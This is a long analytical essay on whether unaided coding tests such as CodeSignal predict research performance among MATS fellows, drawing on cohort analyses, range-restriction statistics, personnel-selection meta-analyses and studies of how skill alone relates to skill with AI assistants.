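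*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the things learners forget mostly don't matter. Its author, now a research manager at MATS, thinks new researchers are held back by a lack of skills that ARENA's tidy exercises don't teach, such as designing experiments and coding with language models. The author wants to replace most of the teaching with four one-week research sprints. A commenter who has completed both ARENA and MATS largely agrees, saying that solving the exercises hadn't made them a much better researcher and that people can now leave most of the details to agents. But the commenter would keep the material on how transformers work.

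James Hindmarch, who leads the bootcamp, replied that the sprints might well be more effective for people who had already done the exercises, but that most people struggle to work through them alone and many other programs already offer research. This seems to me an accurate description of what a bootcamp is for, but it leaves open how much of each exercise learners should write.

ARENA could test whether its participants retain less when an assistant writes the code. Each pair could do some exercises with explanations only and others with full delegation, in random order, and everyone could answer a few questions without AI a week later. Because each person would work under both rules, a single cohort might be enough to reveal a large effect. With two separate groups, ARENA would need about 30 people in each, or more than two cohorts in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference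 as big as Shen and Tamkin's. The questions could go in the two-minute form that participants already fill in at the end of every day.

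## Whether unaided coding scores predict research performance

An unaided coding score is useful to a fellowship only if people who program well without AI also do better research. The most detailed evidence from an AI safety program is in *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It recommends that MATS drop its CodeSignal coding test or give it less weight.

### Coding scores in three cohorts

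The summer 2026 MATS cohort was cohort 10.0. Applicants to the three cohorts before it took the same test, which CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment ICA rules* describes. Candidates have 90 minutes for one project with four levels. They start with basic operations, add features at each level, and by the fourth have to rework their earlier code without breaking it. Scores range from 200 to 600.

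MATS checked whether high scorers were more likely to get in, and whether their mentors then rated them more highly. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and the average of the four is the fellow's overall rating. The results come from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*:

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor rating |
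|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.709 | 57 | −0.106 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.703 | 70 | −0.184 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.783 | 71 | +0.022 |

A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But among admitted applicants, those with higher scores did not get better ratings. MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox".

The first half of the paradox is unsurprising because reviewers in these cohorts could see the coding scores, so the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test.

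The second half depends on incomplete data. Mentors rated 275 fellows across the three cohorts, but only 198 of them had a coding score. MATS doesn't explain the gap. Some of the other 77 may have been in policy or theory streams that didn't need a coding test. MATS also counted an applicant's score as 0 if it had marked them as cheating.

The overall rating is also an odd standard for a coding test, because mission alignment makes up a quarter of it. Averaged across the three cohorts, coding scores correlated at about −0.03 with domain skill, −0.07 with research execution and −0.25 with mission alignment. MATS describes the correlations with individual ratings as small and inconsistent, but the one with mission alignment was negative in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Mentors tended to think better programmers less committed to MATS's aims, though not noticeably worse at research.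 Higher scorers did no better on research execution, which is the fairest comparison.

### Which rule on AI applied

The scores are evidence about unaided skill only if the tests banned AI. MATS's analyses don't state a rule for any of the tests, so it has to be pieced together:

| Test | Cohorts | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment | 7.0 to 9.0 | A ban without supervision, according to yeedrag, who took a MATS coding test for winter 2026 |
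| Custom CodeSignal test | 10.0 | MATS's default ban, unless the test lifted it |
| Five-hour take-home from Anthropic and OpenAI | 10.0 | The same default, unless the companies lifted it |
| Research-taste test | 10.0 | At least some uses banned, since MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI |

CodeSignal's *General Coding Assessment Rules and Setup*, which covers a similar test, lets candidates look up syntax on the web but not ask an AI for it. CodeSignal's *How do I prepare for this coding test* says that rules differ from test to test, so the test MATS used may not have had the same rule.

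The rule on AI use is least certain for the take-home, because Anthropic's own take-homes don't all have the same rule. If the companies allowed AI in the MATS take-home, comparing its results with coding scores would mean comparing assisted work with unaided work.

### A take-home and a test of research taste

The take-home came from the Megastream, a group of mentors mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI who share an application. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* says the mentors want someone who can "run a lot of experiments quickly". The companies designed the take-home independently of MATS's scoring, so it is a separate check on the coding test.

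In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS reports a correlation of +0.147 (95% confidence interval −0.081 to +0.364) between coding scores and take-home results for the 87 applicants who completed the take-home. The coding test could therefore be anywhere from useless to moderately good at predicting take-home results. It still did about as well as anything else MATS had. The correlation was +0.152 for the software-engineering part of the application score and only +0.046 for the application score as a whole.

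Coding test scores may well predict take-home scores better than they predict a mentor's opinion of the candidate. People who can get a program working by a deadline tend to do well on both tests, and neither test lasts long enough for a bad choice of research question to matter much.

The application score and the research-taste test were about equally good at predicting which applicants streams ranked (AUCs of 0.624 and 0.634 for the same people). The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so each may add something the other misses. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the taste test to the application score raised the AUC by 0.045, while adding the coding test raised it by 0.011, though either gain could be due to chance.

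Coding test scores agreed with mentors' choices in three cohorts but didn't predict the ratings that followed, so agreement with mentors' choices isn't enough to show that a test predicts performance. MATS had no mentor ratings for cohort 10.0 when it published the analysis. That cohort has since finished, so MATS may now be able to check whether research taste predicts ratings any better.

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives too much weight to agreement with mentors' choices. MATS let 14 applicants through to the streams because their coding scores were in the top 10%, although their application scores had not earned them a place. Streams ranked five of them and none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way, and MATS concludes that the special route added clear value. But the strong coders' application scores averaged 2.55 out of 4, slightly above the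 average for everyone who reached the streams, while the weakest 14 averaged 0.06. The strong coders would probably have been ranked more often than the weakest 14 whatever their coding scores.

### Why a null result among fellows can mislead

Mentors' ratings may be subject to range restriction, because mentors can rate only the people MATS admits, about 4–7% of applicants. If nearly all of those people program well, the differences in their skill may be too small to affect their research much, even if programming skill matters a great deal among applicants as a whole.

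A standard formula gives the size of the effect when an organisation selects people on the test score itself:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation between scores and later performance among all applicants, r′ is the same correlation among fellows, and u is the standard deviation of fellows' scores divided by that of applicants' scores. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 points for applicants and 50 for fellows, so u is 0.5. If r is 0.4, then r′ is 0.2 divided by the square root of 0.88, or about 0.21. A useful test can therefore look poor when only fellows are measured, and with just 57 of them it could easily look worthless.

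*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that MATS's application score has an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who was ranked when everyone on the empirical track is included, but 0.68 when only those who reached the streams are. Some of the drop occurs because MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams, so low scorers had almost no chance of being ranked.

The formula assumes that an extra 50 points matters as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which may be wrong for programming. Somebody who scores 300 may be unable to get an experiment running, while a fellow with 600 may have no real advantage over one with 550. In that case the test would be good at screening out people who can't do the work, but a study of fellows would find no link between scores and research performance, because hardly any of those people became fellows.

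### What the three cohorts rule out

Each cohort is small, but together they are more informative. The pooled correlation, weighted by cohort size, is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to +0.05. This treats MATS's rank correlations as ordinary ones, which makes the interval slightly too narrow. The three results differ no more than chance would explain, so combining them is reasonable.

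If coding scores had a correlation of 0.4 with mentor ratings among applicants, and selection had halved the spread of scores, the correlation among MATS fellows would be about 0.21. The interval excludes 0.21, and MATS would very probably have found a positive correlation if the true value were that high.

A narrower spread of scores among the fellows could still reduce a correlation of 0.4 to 0.05, but only if it were about an eighth of the applicants' spread. MATS doesn't report the spread, but a rough check is possible. If scores followed a bell curve and MATS had simply taken the top 12%, about the share it admitted from those with scores in cohort 7.0, the fellows would still have had about 40% of the applicants' spread. MATS relied on the scores much less than that. With a strict cutoff, every admitted applicant would have outscored every rejected one, and the AUC would have been 1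 rather than 0.7 or 0.8.

The scores may not follow a bell curve, though, because the maximum is 600 and yeedrag put the average at 540. If many fellows scored near the maximum, their scores would be closer together than this estimate suggests. Even so, range restriction alone probably can't reconcile MATS's results with a strong link between coding scores and mentor ratings.

### Weak coders with other strengths

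MATS also looks at research experience, references, essays and motivation, so an applicant with a mediocre coding score needs to be stronger in these areas than a brilliant programmer does to get in. Among the fellows, weaker coders will therefore tend to have more of these other strengths. If those strengths also help with research, they can cancel out the advantage of being a better programmer.

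One example is the autumn 2026 applicant who joined an OpenAI stream despite a coding score of 435. According to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, this applicant had three research papers and thinks a detailed essay was the main reason for getting an interview. If this fellow does well, that will be evidence against the coding test in any study of fellows. But it would not show how well someone with the same score and no papers would do, because MATS would probably have rejected that person.

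This effect can be much larger than ordinary range restriction. Suppose MATS forms an overall judgement of every applicant and admits the top 12%. Let the correlations among applicants be:

- 0.43 between coding scores and MATS's judgement, which gives an AUC for admission of about 0.73, the average of the three cohorts
- 0.5 between MATS's judgement and later mentor ratings
- 0.2 between coding scores and later mentor ratings

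If all three follow bell curves, the correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings among fellows is only about 0.03. The simple formula gives 0.18, because the fellows' coding scores are still 92% as spread out as the applicants'. MATS could therefore admit people with a wide range of coding scores and find no correlation, even if the test has some value.

This explanation fits the data only if the link between coding scores and ratings is modest. If the correlation among applicants were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same calculation would give 0.27 among fellows, far above anything MATS found. Even if MATS's judgement had a correlation of 0.7 with later ratings, which would be remarkably good, the result would be 0.21.

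This kind of selection would produce the negative correlation with mission alignment. Applicants with ordinary coding scores may have got in partly because they were clearly committed to AI safety, and their mentors may later have noticed the same commitment. The pattern could appear among fellows even if strong programmers in general care no less about AI safety than others do.

### How good the mentors' ratings are

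A test can't predict a rating well if the rating is mostly noise. Most mentors work with only a few fellows, and some rate more generously than others, so one mentor's 7 may be another's 9. Fellows also get projects of different difficulty, and some projects fail through no fault of the fellow.

The four separate ratings add less information than they might because they overlap. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, MATS found that a single overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in them. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed with a fellow gives high marks for everything. A mentor's rating of research execution therefore probably also reflects how much the mentor likes working with the fellow, though good fellows may really be good at several things.

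Reviewers' grades on the research plans that MATS fellows write during the program are a second measure of how fellows do. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in the same three cohorts. Reviewers and mentors may be judging different things, or one or both groups may be judging badly.

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests how noisy mentors' ratings might be. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at about 0.52 on average. If MATS mentors are equally consistent, coding scores that correlate at 0.28 with fellows' real performance would correlate at 0.20 with mentors' ratings.

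But noise can't be the whole explanation, because other parts of the application predicted the ratings. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, those scores together explained 16% and 18% of the variation in mentor ratings. The ratings were just as noisy for these scores as for the coding test, and MATS had also used these scores in selection. This is evidence that the coding test in particular was a weak predictor. The reviewers did have one advantage, because they scored applicants on motivation and mentors later rated participants on mission alignment, which is related.

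Some of MATS's other figures overstate how well application data predict performance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined all its measures of each applicant, including the coding score, and explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor evaluation scores in the three cohorts. The 8% came from five measures and 57 fellows, and five columns of random numbers would explain about as much. After a standard correction for the number of measures, the other two figures fall to about 23% and 12%.

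Publications would be a useful alternative, since they don't depend directly on a mentor's impression. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for models that include the coding score among other measures. However, MATS tested these models on the same people it used to build them, as few as 21 in one cohort, which inflates the AUCs. The paper singles out an applicant's earlier publication record as useful and gives no separate figure for coding.

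### Scores that may not have been unaided

Some applicants probably used AI despite the ban. If any of them became fellows, their scores make the test look less accurate than it would be if everyone complied.

If a fifth of fellows cheated, and their scores were unrelated to their skill but otherwise looked like everyone else's, a correlation of 0.25 would fall by about a fifth, to 0.20. Nearly everyone would have to cheat to hide a strong correlation completely, unless the cheats were also worse researchers. Then far fewer would be enough, because they would combine high scores with low ratings.

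Nobody knows how many fellows did this. In the next cohort, a detector flagged text in the applications of 772 out of 2,104 people, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, but the rate of AI use may differ between essays and coding tests. This uncertainty matters for the argument about bans. MATS's results are a fair test of how useful its unsupervised coding scores were in practice, but they are weaker evidence about whether unaided skill matters, because a supervised test might have measured that skill better.

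### What other employers' tests predict

Psychologists have studied hiring tests for much longer than AI safety programs have existed, and with many more people. For years the standard summary was Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). It put the correlation with job performance at 0.54 for work tests, the highest of any method, and 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers the same way.

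Newer estimates are lower. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ranks structured interviews first, at 0.42, and puts work tests at 0.33. The work-test figure comes from a review by Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), who found an average correlation of 0.26 before allowing for noise in the performance ratings.

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. If the correlation among employees is 0.30, reversing the formula gives a correlation among applicants of 0.42 when u is 0.67, but 0.30 when u is 1. Researchers had often taken u from studies in which employers hired people based on the test, then applied it to studies in which employers tested existing staff. Those staff had been hired in some other way, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants'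 scores.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that range restriction can still be large enough to matter in studies of existing staff, because whatever got those people hired may be related to what the test measures. Sackett and colleagues answered that researchers shouldn't correct for range restriction without good evidence of its size.

Unlike employers who test existing staff, MATS used coding scores to choose its fellows, so some correction is justified. But nobody can calculate it properly until MATS publishes the spread of scores among applicants and fellows. Guessing a value of u small enough to make the coding test look good would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues describe.

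The average work test would probably have predicted ratings slightly better than MATS's did. If coding scores had the typical correlation of 0.26 with ratings among applicants, selecting on several strengths, as in the earlier example, would reduce it to about 0.10 among fellows, just outside the range that fits MATS's data. A correlation of 0.2 among applicants fits the results better. With that correlation, if two random applicants both joined the program, the one with the higher coding score would get the better rating about 56% of the time.

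The coding test may have predicted performance less well than average because its tasks differ from a fellow's work. CodeSignal sells it for evaluating mid-to-senior engineers, according to its *Industry Coding Framework*. Candidates get a specification and write a program that meets it, while a fellow has to decide what to build and whether the result means anything, usually over 12 weeks and with a mentor's help. The test might predict performance better for software engineers at METR or UK AISI, whose work is closer to the test's tasks. The general averages also come from ordinary jobs and from before AI assistants, so they are only a rough guide for fellows or engineers.

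Structured interviews are a promising alternative for a fellowship, though their results vary a lot between studies. Interviewing 900 people would take a lot of time, but interviewing a shortlist is practical. Mentors at MATS often interview applicants already, so giving each stream's applicants the same questions and using a common scoring guide would add little work.

MATS's advice to drop CodeSignal or give it less weight makes sense if reviewers are using it to choose an applicant who scored 600 over one who scored 540. MATS's data give no reason to think the higher scorer will be the better fellow, and the 924 applicants to cohort 9.0 spent up to 1,386 hours in total taking the test. A low pass mark would need a different justification, because MATS admitted too few people with very low scores to learn how they would do. MATS could perhaps check which programming tasks fellows can't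 avoid and test only those.

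## Whether skill without AI carries over to work with AI

MATS tested its applicants' coding without AI, but its fellows can use AI in their research. This could be one reason the coding scores predicted so little. A test that bans AI can identify who will be good at the job only if the people who program best alone also do best with an AI assistant. Otherwise, it favours the wrong people, even if every applicant obeys the ban.

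To find out, a researcher would give the same people two similar tasks, one with an assistant and one without, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Most studies of AI at work report something else, such as how much people gain on average or which people gain most. Four imaginary candidates show why those figures don't answer the question:

| Candidate | Score alone | With an assistant, case A | With an assistant, case B |
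|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Ben | 65 | 86 | 78 |
| Chloe | 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Dmitri | 35 | 78 | 86 |

In both cases, the average score rises from 57.5 to 84, the weakest candidate gains most, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from 45 points to 12 or 14. But in case A the order stays the same and the correlation is 1, so the unaided test perfectly predicts who will do best with an assistant. In case B the correlation is −0.65, and an employer who hired the top two from the unaided test would get Amira and Ben, who are the worst two with an assistant.

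### What is left for people to do

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Claude now writes 90% of the company's code. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial site, dates the figure to September 2026. It adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

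*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work was done in "collaboration" with Claude, meaning that it could do large parts of the work under close human direction.

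METR spent 11 weeks examining how AI affected Anthropic's progress. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

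Safety researchers describe a similar division of labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says that people now write very little code by hand, but that a researcher's job also includes thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa also quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that AI was speeding up "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Models may have taken over some of the judgement since then, but they aren't yet good enough to do all of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

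People also still have to decide what is worth building. Kwa says METR staff now generate plenty of barely useful code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another.

Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate what all this does to a researcher's output:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If code increases eightfold, as it had at Anthropic by spring 2026, and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and much of the extra code may be worth less than the old code.)

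The same formula shows how an assistant could change which of two researchers is better. Suppose one writes twice as much code and the other does 50% more of everything else. Without AI, the faster programmer produces about 15% more research. If an assistant multiplies both people's code by eight, the faster programmer keeps the same lead. But if it does nearly all the coding, so that both end up with the same amount of code, the other researcher produces 22% more. Whether unaided coding skill carries over depends on which of these effects an assistant has.

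### A coding test and an agent

The best direct evidence on programming comes from Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su's *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026). They gave 100 students an unaided 12-question computer science test with a 25-minute limit. It covered definitions, following what code does, and filling in missing code. The questions used pseudocode, an informal notation, so that nobody benefited from knowing a particular programming language.

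The same students also had to build small applications by instructing an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They explored a working example, such as a meal planner, then tried to get the agent to reproduce or extend it. They had no written specification to paste into the chat, so they had to work out what the program did and describe it themselves. They never saw the code. A human grader scored how closely each finished application behaved like the target.

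The correlation between the two scores was 0.39, though with 100 students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.54. If the scores follow bell curves, then in about 63% of random pairs, the student who did better on the unaided test would also do better with the agent. The computer-science score still predicted success after Thorgeirsson and colleagues allowed for general reasoning ability.

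This is encouraging for defenders of unaided tests, but 63% still means many mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from noise in the tests. If students' scores on each test would correlate at 0.7 with their scores on a retake, the underlying abilities would correlate at about 0.56 (0.39 / 0.7). The students also could not read or edit the code, and a researcher who can do both would probably benefit more from knowing how to program.

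Each student wrote an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical idea to a non-expert, and the essay scores also correlated with success at directing the agent, at 0.29. A programming test would not measure writing ability, but an application essay might if the applicant wrote it alone.

### Two abilities or one

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked more directly whether skill with AI is separate from skill alone. (Ben Weidmann is not the Theo Weidmann who worked with Thorgeirsson.) They analysed the answers of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They used item response theory, which estimates each person's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are.

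*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports that modeling each person as having a second ability for working with AI improved predictions by 50.9 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, about five times the standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence for two abilities, because adding the second wouldn't improve the predictions if one ability explained both kinds of work.

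However, two separate abilities can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people with the highest ability still performed best overall with AI, even though weaker people gained more from it. This looks more like case A than case B, so an unaided test would probably have identified many of the right people.

A test without AI would have missed theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. People who were better at this did better with AI but no better alone. Riedl and Weidmann think the same ability helps people infer what information a model lacks and supply it. A selector could look for this in an exercise without AI, for example by asking applicants to write instructions for a colleague who has never seen the project.

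These participants used GPT-4o, which raised their performance by 29 percentage points, or Llama-3.1-8B, which raised it by 23. Both models are now old, and newer agents can open a project's files and find much of the context, which may make it less important for users to explain everything well. But an agent that works alone for hours on a misunderstanding wastes more time than a chatbot that gives one bad answer.

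In another experiment, people played a board game with help from an AI and then without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.307 between the two results among 97 players, so those who did better with AI tended to do worse alone.

The order of the rounds weakens this result as evidence against unaided tests. Players who let the AI choose their moves may have done well in that round and learned little for the next. Applicants go in the opposite order, taking an unaided test before they start work with AI. The experiment is better evidence against judging people's unaided skill by their assisted work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports that conclusion with logic puzzles, where people later did worse alone than their results with AI suggested.

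Coding with AI may also require a different kind of mental work than coding without it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that a marker of mental effort in programmers' brain activity was lower when they used AI. Programmers may have to concentrate less on each line and more on whether the whole program is right, which traditional coding tests hardly measure.

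### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known comparison of the same programmers with and without AI. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, which reprints the abstract, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

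Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This result describes tools from February to June 2025 and is no longer a guide to how much AI helps. The more lasting lesson is that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, even though they had just done tasks both with and without it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but had trouble finding people who would work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, therefore regard its results as unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. For both groups, the true effect could have been zero.

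The real savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

A work test that bans AI could put off the same kind of person. Applicants have more reason to accept a 90-minute ban than these developers had to accept one for half their work, but those who rely on AI most may still prefer to apply elsewhere.

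### Large gains and small ones

For selecting candidates, the average gain from AI matters less than how much gains differ between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

Differences of that size wouldn't change many rankings. A developer who takes 10 hours to do a task alone would take 9.4 hours if AI saved 6% of the time. One who takes 13 hours alone would take 9.75 if AI saved 25%, and would still be slightly slower.

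More recent data suggest much bigger differences. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. These estimates ranged from about 1.5 times the time actually spent for one person to about 13 times for another. If the 10-hour developer had the smallest of these gains and the 13-hour developer the largest, the first would take nearly seven hours with AI and the second about one hour.

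METR reasonably treats these figures as upper bounds, since people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and sometimes for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The model also tended to overestimate how long the work would take without AI. But even if the real range were only from 1.2 to 4 times, the 13-hour developer would finish far sooner.

The person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This doesn't prove that running several agents caused the savings. If it did cause them, keeping track of several agents would be a valuable skill, and a test with one small task would not let anyone show it. METR's 2025 trial had the same limitation because developers worked on one issue at a time. In the second trial, some developers used several agents at once, but this made METR's measurements of time per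 task unreliable.

Selectors can't find out who works well with AI by asking. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who know how badly developers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, reported the smallest increases in value. Seven people gave at least two estimates of ten times or more. METR was able to review public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

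A newer design would suit selectors better, because people are much easier to compare when they all do the same task than when they choose their own. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show whether unaided skill carries over.

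### Who gains most from an assistant

Some researchers expect AI assistants to help weaker workers most, by supplying the skills they lack. Others expect experts to gain most, because experts know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. Either can happen, depending on how often the assistant is right.

Suppose a beginner solves 40% of problems alone and an expert solves 80%. When they work with an AI assistant, the beginner accepts whatever it suggests, while the expert checks every answer, keeps the correct ones and fixes 80% of the wrong ones.

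| Person | Alone | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accepts everything | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| Expert who checks | 80% | 98% | 86% |
| Expert who ignores the assistant | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When the assistant is usually right, the beginner gains 50 points and the expert who checks its answers gains 18, which leaves the expert eight points ahead. When it is usually wrong, the beginner loses 10 points and the expert who checks gains 6, which leaves the expert 56 points ahead. The expert falls behind the beginner only when the expert ignores an assistant that is usually right.

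Studies of writing, customer service and routine programming mostly resemble the 90% column. In an experiment that *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews, 95 freelance programmers built a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot were about 56% faster, and the less experienced programmers gained most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which more educated people outscored less educated people by 0.548 standard deviations without AI. Less educated people with AI did better than more educated people without it. A gap remained when both groups had AI, with 21% of the more educated group reaching the top scores compared with 13% of the less educated group.

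The other column fits tasks where the assistant is often wrong in ways a weak worker can't see. *AI and jobs* also describes a mathematics task on which ChatGPT made results worse, especially for people of low ability, who struggled to spot its misleading answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and productivity, cites similar findings by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) for tasks beyond a model's abilities.

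Real people are usually more sceptical of AI advice than the imaginary beginner. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people planned trips first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice was misleading, their average score fell only from 0.473 to 0.457. Groups that started with low scores also finished with low scores. These are group averages, so individuals within a group could have changed rank, but people's initial skill mattered far more than the bad advice.

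Some experts make little use of AI. In a field experiment at Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI use was 39.3% among the staff with the lowest customer ratings and 18.3% among those with the highest. The best staff may have been right to use it less. But people often don't get the full benefit of a good model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two working alone. One likely reason is that people overruled the AI when it was right.

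The benefit of coding agents doesn't always rise or fall steadily with experience. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that Microsoft engineers with 5 to 15 years at the company merged 21.5% more code changes when they used agents three days a week. Both newer and longer-serving engineers had larger increases. Perhaps the newer engineers benefited from the agent's knowledge and the longest-serving ones from their own. However, the number of merged changes is a crude measure of good work.

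Statistics about who gains most from AI can also mislead, because a person's gain is their assisted score minus their unaided one. Someone who does unusually badly on the unaided task will seem to gain a lot, even if the assistant helped them no more than it helped others. If the two scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between unaided score and gain would still be about −0.71. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.730 among 38 children who wrote stories with and without AI, and acknowledges this problem. On its own, that figure is not evidence that AI helps weaker writers in particular.

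### Which unaided skills are worth testing

For a safety researcher, writing a standard training loop or drawing a chart now belongs in the 90% column. Being good at these tasks without AI may still help someone when they work with an assistant, but probably only a little. It could easily matter less than whether they use the assistant at all, or how many agents they can keep track of.

Choosing the right control, or noticing that the same statement appears in both the training and the test data, is closer to the 30% column. A person who can do this alone should be much better with an assistant than one who can't. An unaided test in which applicants look for the fault in an experiment is therefore more likely to predict their work with AI than one in which they write a program from scratch. I infer this from other kinds of work, since none of these studies tested safety researchers both with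 and without AI, and there are fewer and fewer tasks that assistants do badly.

MATS could test fairly cheaply whether skill without AI carries over to work with AI. It could give 100 shortlisted applicants two short research tasks, one with a supplied assistant and one under supervision without AI, and decide at random which task each person does with help. If the two scores correlated at 0.4, the true correlation would probably be between 0.22 and 0.55. That would rule out the unassisted score being either a near-perfect proxy for the assisted score or a useless one. Once mentors had rated the applicants who got in, MATS could also check which score better predicted those ratings.

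## Whether a test that allows AI can still separate candidates

A test that allows AI can't separate candidates well if an assistant can do all of it alone, as happened with Ines and Karl, the imaginary applicants who both scored 85. A test's *AI-alone baseline* is the score an AI model gets with no human help. Anthropic's performance engineering team has let candidates use AI in its take-home since early 2024 and has published an account of how the baseline rose above nearly all of their scores.

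### A chip that doesn't exist

Performance engineers make programs run faster on the chips that train and run AI models. In November 2023, Anthropic had secured more chips than its engineers could handle, and an appeal on Twitter brought in more promising candidates than it could interview. Tristan Hume, one of the performance engineering team's leads, spent two weeks designing a take-home test to pick out the best of them. He wrote about the test in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026.

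Hume wrote a simulator for an imaginary chip. Candidates received a slow program for it, which moved a batch of values down a branching tree, and had to make it finish in as few cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock, as possible. The chip can carry out several instructions in one cycle if the programmer packs them together, and some instructions handle eight numbers at once. For example, adding 1 to each of 64 numbers takes 64 cycles if done one at a time, 8 with the eight-number instructions, and 4 if two of those fit in each cycle.

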